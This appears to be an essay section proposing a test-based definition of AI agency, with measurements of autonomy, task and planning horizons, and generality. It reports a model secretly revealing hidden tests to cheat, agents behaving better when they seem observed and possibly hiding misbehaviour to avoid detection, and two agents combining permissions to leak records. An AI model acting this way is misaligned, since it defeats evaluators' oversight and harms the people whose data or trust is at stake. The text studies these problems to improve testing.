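A log of successful work doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. The coding agent might have converted the dates because it wanted a working database, or because engineers' logs usually continue that way. To tell which, the tester has to change something and see whether the agent's behaviour changes in response.

The tester could put an obstacle in the model's way. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks that always fell down at a height fixed in advance, and recorded whether they gave up or started again. But starting again isn't enough to show that a model has a goal, because language models can get stuck repeating the same output, as Everitt and colleagues warn about a similar task. So the tester should also change the goal, for instance by telling the model halfway through that nobody needs the tower any more. A model that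 is building because it was asked for a tower will stop, while one stuck in a loop will carry on.

An evaluator should also change details that are irrelevant to the goal, since these shouldn't affect what the model does. Arghal and colleagues gave their model mazes with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. If nothing else favoured either route, a model pursuing only the goal would have picked it up about half the time.

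When a system's behaviour doesn't follow the goal, the system may be unable to pursue it or may not be trying. Suppose the engineer leaves a damaged column in the database and the agent repairs it in 6 of 20 runs. She then assigns the same repair as the agent's only job, and it succeeds in 19 of 20. The agent could nearly always have repaired the column, so in the original runs it used about a third of the relevant ability. If it had succeeded in only 6 of 20 runs when the repair was its only job, she could have learned about its skill from the original result, but not about its goals.

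This comparison can mislead if a model hides its ability in the easier test, because it will then appear to use all the ability it has. In Everitt and colleagues' measure, a score above 1 would show that the testers had underestimated the model's ability. But a model that held back equally in both tests would score about 1, so a good score is reassuring only if the ability test is reliable.

### Separate numbers, with success rates

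A single score for agency would hide what people most need to know. A system that plans well but asks for approval before every step could get the same average as one that plans badly and never asks. Bean and colleagues use a model's "agentic capabilities" as an example of something with many components, and recommend measuring each component separately in such cases.

But giving abilities separate names doesn't guarantee that tests measure them separately. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and compared how the tests ranked them. Tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as tests of the same ability did. One widely used test of social bias ranked the models more like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias. They excluded multi-turn tests, so their results don't directly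 cover agents, but scores for planning, autonomy and generality could also fail to measure separate abilities.

Correlations alone can't show whether autonomy and planning horizon are separate properties. Height and weight are correlated but distinct, and larger models may score higher on both measures simply because they are better at everything. Changing one property on purpose would be more informative. If the engineer turns on approvals, the agent's autonomy should fall while its planning horizon stays the same. If both scores fall, at least one measure is affected by something other than the property it is meant to measure.

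Every time horizon needs a stated success rate and range of uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon was over ten times as long as the 80 per cent horizon. METR estimated the 50 per cent horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

Planning horizons could also be stated at a given success rate. A tester could offer the system a series of choices in which a small sacrifice now brings a larger benefit some number of steps later. The choices would have to be unfamiliar so that the system couldn't rely on habit. If the system made the worthwhile choice 90 per cent of the time when the benefit was 5 steps away, and 50 per cent of the time when it was 40 steps away, its planning horizon at 50 per cent would be 40 steps.

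Testers also have to decide how to count cheating before they see the results. Otherwise, they could choose the rule that gives the result they prefer, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results differed greatly depending on the rule. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests its final answer had to pass. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so testers should fix the wording in advance too. If they publish the number of honest successes, failures and runs that involved cheating, readers who prefer a different rule can recalculate the result.

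Finally, the definition should leave out consciousness. Nobody knows how to test for it in a machine, so a definition that required it could never settle whether the coding agent qualifies. Many people who catalogue AI agents already leave it out. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for what a program does, without attributing consciousness or intentions to it.

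### A candidate definition

A definition that meets these requirements could go like this:

A system, meaning a stated model, scaffold and set of permissions, is an agent with respect to a goal and a stated range of environments if it meets two conditions. First, it achieves the goal more often than a stated baseline does. Second, when testers change the goal, block the usual route to it, or change what an action does, the goal predicts the system's behaviour better than any simpler rule on a stated list.

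Anyone who applies the definition also reports five things separately:

- goal-directedness: how much of its relevant ability the system uses for the goal
- autonomy: how often people instruct, approve or correct it, and whether it could do without them
- task horizon, at a stated success rate
- planning horizon, at a stated success rate
- generality: the kinds of task on which it reaches a stated standard.

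The testers decide what counts as cheating before the first run.

This definition combines ideas from the philosophy of mind, reinforcement learning and AI testing. It isn't an established standard, and nobody has tried it on a large number of systems. The verdict depends mostly on the second condition, which is only as reliable as the list of simpler rules. If the testers forget a rule that explains everything the system does, they will wrongly call the system an agent.

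### The four test systems

The table applies the definition to the thermostat, the chess engine, the chatbot and the coding agent.

| | Thermostat | Chess engine | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal considered | Room at the set temperature | Winning the game | The user's program works | The new database works |
| Agent by this definition? | No | Yes, within chess | No | Probably, but needs testing |
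| Goal-directedness | None beyond a simple rule | High by design, no comparable score | None towards this goal | Not measured |
| Autonomy | High | High during a game | None | High while approvals are off |
| Task horizon | Months, trivially | At least a full game | None for repairs | With Claude Opus 4.5, 289 minutes at 50%, 27 minutes at 80% |
| Planning horizon | None | Many moves | Not measured | Not measured |
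| Generality | One task | One game | Very broad, in conversation | Broad within software |

The thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees better than a heater that switches on at random, so it meets the first condition. It fails the second, because the rule "turn the machine on below the set temperature" predicts its behaviour at least as well as the goal does, and better once it is connected to an air conditioner. It does only one thing and doesn't look ahead. However, it runs for years without instructions and does a job that would keep a person at the dial for months, so its autonomy and task horizon are both high. Measuring agency by either alone would rank it above the coding agent.

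For the chess engine, one simpler rule is "capture the most valuable piece you can". When that capture is a trap, the engine plays something else, as we would expect if its goal is to win. It always plays the move its search scores highest, so it uses its full ability, but it has no score on the scale that Everitt and colleagues used for language models. Once a game begins, it needs no help. A tournament game can take people several hours, and the engine would beat almost any human player, so its task horizon is at least that long. Its planning horizon is unusually easy to read because the program displays how many moves ahead it is searching. All these entries hold only for legal chess positions. A tester who wanted the engine to lose would have to rewrite its scoring, which would make it a different system under the definition.

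The chatbot can't run the user's program or see whether it works. If its advice fails, it won't adjust unless the user reports the error, and then the user is doing part of the work. So it isn't an agent with respect to a working program, and it has no autonomy or task horizon for repairs. It might have a long task horizon for written answers, but METR's figures don't measure that because they come from models with tools. It may also plan within a reply. Arghal and colleagues cite studies in which language models chose later words before writing the words that lead up to them, but nobody appears to have used such findings to measure a planning horizon.

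The coding agent easily beats a baseline of doing nothing, and it changes its approach when something blocks it. Experiments like the one with the damaged column are needed to distinguish it from a system that follows the rule "make the tests pass". Its goal-directedness is unmeasured because Everitt and colleagues tested older models and excluded reasoning models. Its autonomy is high only because the engineer turned approvals off. The task horizon in the table assumes that the agent runs on Claude Opus 4.5, and it comes from METR's tasks, which are tidier than the engineer's database. The agent's planning horizon may be the most important gap, because the argument that agents could become dangerous depends on it. The agent is less general than the chatbot, even though they share a model, because it can access only the company's software.

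### One model in two scaffolds

The definition treats the same model in two scaffolds as two systems, which may seem excessive if the scaffold makes little difference. METR (2026) compared the task horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in a very simple loop with its horizon in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of the samples, which is nearly a tie. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in one of METR's in only 14.5 per cent of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

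*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post, claims that much of the recent improvement in real work came from scaffolds like Claude Code and Codex, and that METR misses this improvement because it doesn't test them. METR had tested them, but the criticism may still be partly right. People mostly use these scaffolds interactively, while METR's tests run with no user present. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do further work for the absent user. A scaffold could therefore make an agent much more useful to an engineer who checks on it every ten minutes without lengthening its horizon when it works alone.

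Two scaffolds for the same model can produce the same task horizon but be designed for different amounts of supervision. A chatbot and a coding agent built on the same model differ far more, so a single judgment about the model's agency would be wrong for at least one of them.

### A group of cooperating agents

Suppose the engineer gives the database job to five agents, one of which divides the work among the others. We could apply the definition to each agent or to the whole group, and the verdicts may differ. If each agent completes its share 80 per cent of the time, and the job needs all five shares, the group succeeds about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), assuming the failures are independent and nobody corrects them. If the agents check one another's work, the group could do better than any single member.

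To find out whether the group is an agent, the tester has to change the whole group's circumstances. If she removes the agent that converts the billing code and the others take over its work, the goal of a working database predicts the group's behavior. If they finish their own shares and stop, she has found several agents, but the group isn't one. Sometimes the group will qualify as an agent when its members don't. One of METR's scaffolds has a subagent that suggests a strategy, others that propose actions and others that rate the proposals, and it executes only the action with the highest rating. Few of these subagents do anything outside the scaffold on their own.

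The group's permissions also have to be listed together. If one agent can read customer records but not send email, and another can send email but not read the records, neither can leak the records on its own. They can leak them together if they can exchange messages.

### A system that knows it is being tested

If a system can recognise tests, a definition based on them may not capture how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose the coding agent repairs the damaged column in 95 per cent of runs when the database is obviously artificial, but in 60 per cent when it looks real. The first figure applies only to environments that the agent can recognise as tests. The definition allows for this because every verdict specifies a range of environments, so the tester should report both figures and the difference between them. Uuk and colleagues include a similar check in their validity criteria.

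A difference between how an agent behaves when it seems to be observed and when it doesn't can be evidence of agency. An agent that is careful only when it seems to be observed may be pursuing a good score or its own release, and the tester can add those goals to her list. She can detect the difference only if some of her tests convince the agent that it isn't being observed. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and was considerably aware of its situation. It still cheated fairly openly, which METR considered somewhat reassuring because it suggests that developers would also notice worse behaviour. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

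Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour. No definition can remove this problem, so judgments about such behaviour will have to rest partly on other evidence, such as records of how the system behaves in actual use.

### Different cut-offs for different purposes

The candidate definition doesn't say how much agency is enough to matter. That depends partly on the cost of mistakes. Let p be the probability that a system belongs to the kind somebody is worried about, M the cost of missing such a system, and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating the system as one of that kind is worthwhile if

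pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If they are equally bad, it is 50 per cent.

A regulator deciding which companies must report their systems should choose a low cut-off, since reporting is a small burden. She should base it on things an inspector can check, such as whether the system can change records and whether anyone approves its actions. A ban would need better evidence, because a mistaken ban would do much more harm. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess. Uuk and colleagues think the weak evidence for that risk is a reason to look for more evidence, but not to dismiss the risk or be alarmed by it.

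An evaluator comparing two agents needs precise measurements and a cut-off for their reliability, but may not need a cut-off for agency. Caban suggests a reliability cut-off based on how closely different graders agree, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. He would accept 0.67 for exploratory research but require 0.80 when the score determines whether a company may release a system. The second figure is his own proposal, but it seems sensible to require more agreement when more depends on the result.

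People who compile lists of agents choose cut-offs that suit their readers. Staufer and colleagues wanted to document products that affect many people. To get into their index, a system has to:

- share the planning and the work with its user, at least
- reliably make three or more tool calls in a row by itself
- have write access to a computer and choose its own tools
- cope with vague instructions and new tasks.

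The product must also be public and usable without programming skills, and it or its developer must be prominent. Of 95 candidates, 30 qualified. The overnight coding agent would probably meet the four conditions for agency, but it could fail the requirement that products be general-purpose. The index includes Claude Code, which can do many other jobs by writing code, but excludes tools that only help with programming. The index relies on public documents and includes no experiments, so a system can qualify based on its developer's description.

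*The AI Agent Index* (2025), the previous edition, listed 67 systems and let its compilers include others at their discretion. The next edition listed only 30 because its criteria were stricter, even though the number of products was growing. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) required only that systems be public and interactive, work in several steps, and use tools or take actions. By that standard, a program whose code fixes every step can count as agentic. That standard suits a study of how people supervise software through its interface, but it would be a poor way to find systems that pursue goals.

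Someone who wants to know whether it would be wrong to delete the coding agent needs different information. The agent's autonomy is irrelevant, because the engineer can't give it moral status by turning off approvals, and the length of the tasks it can finish matters little. Goal-directedness and planning are more relevant if they are evidence of desires, but the definition doesn't require desires and leaves out consciousness. The inequality still applies to her decision, with M as the cost of wronging a being that matters morally, but the five entries in the profile would help her very little in estimating p.
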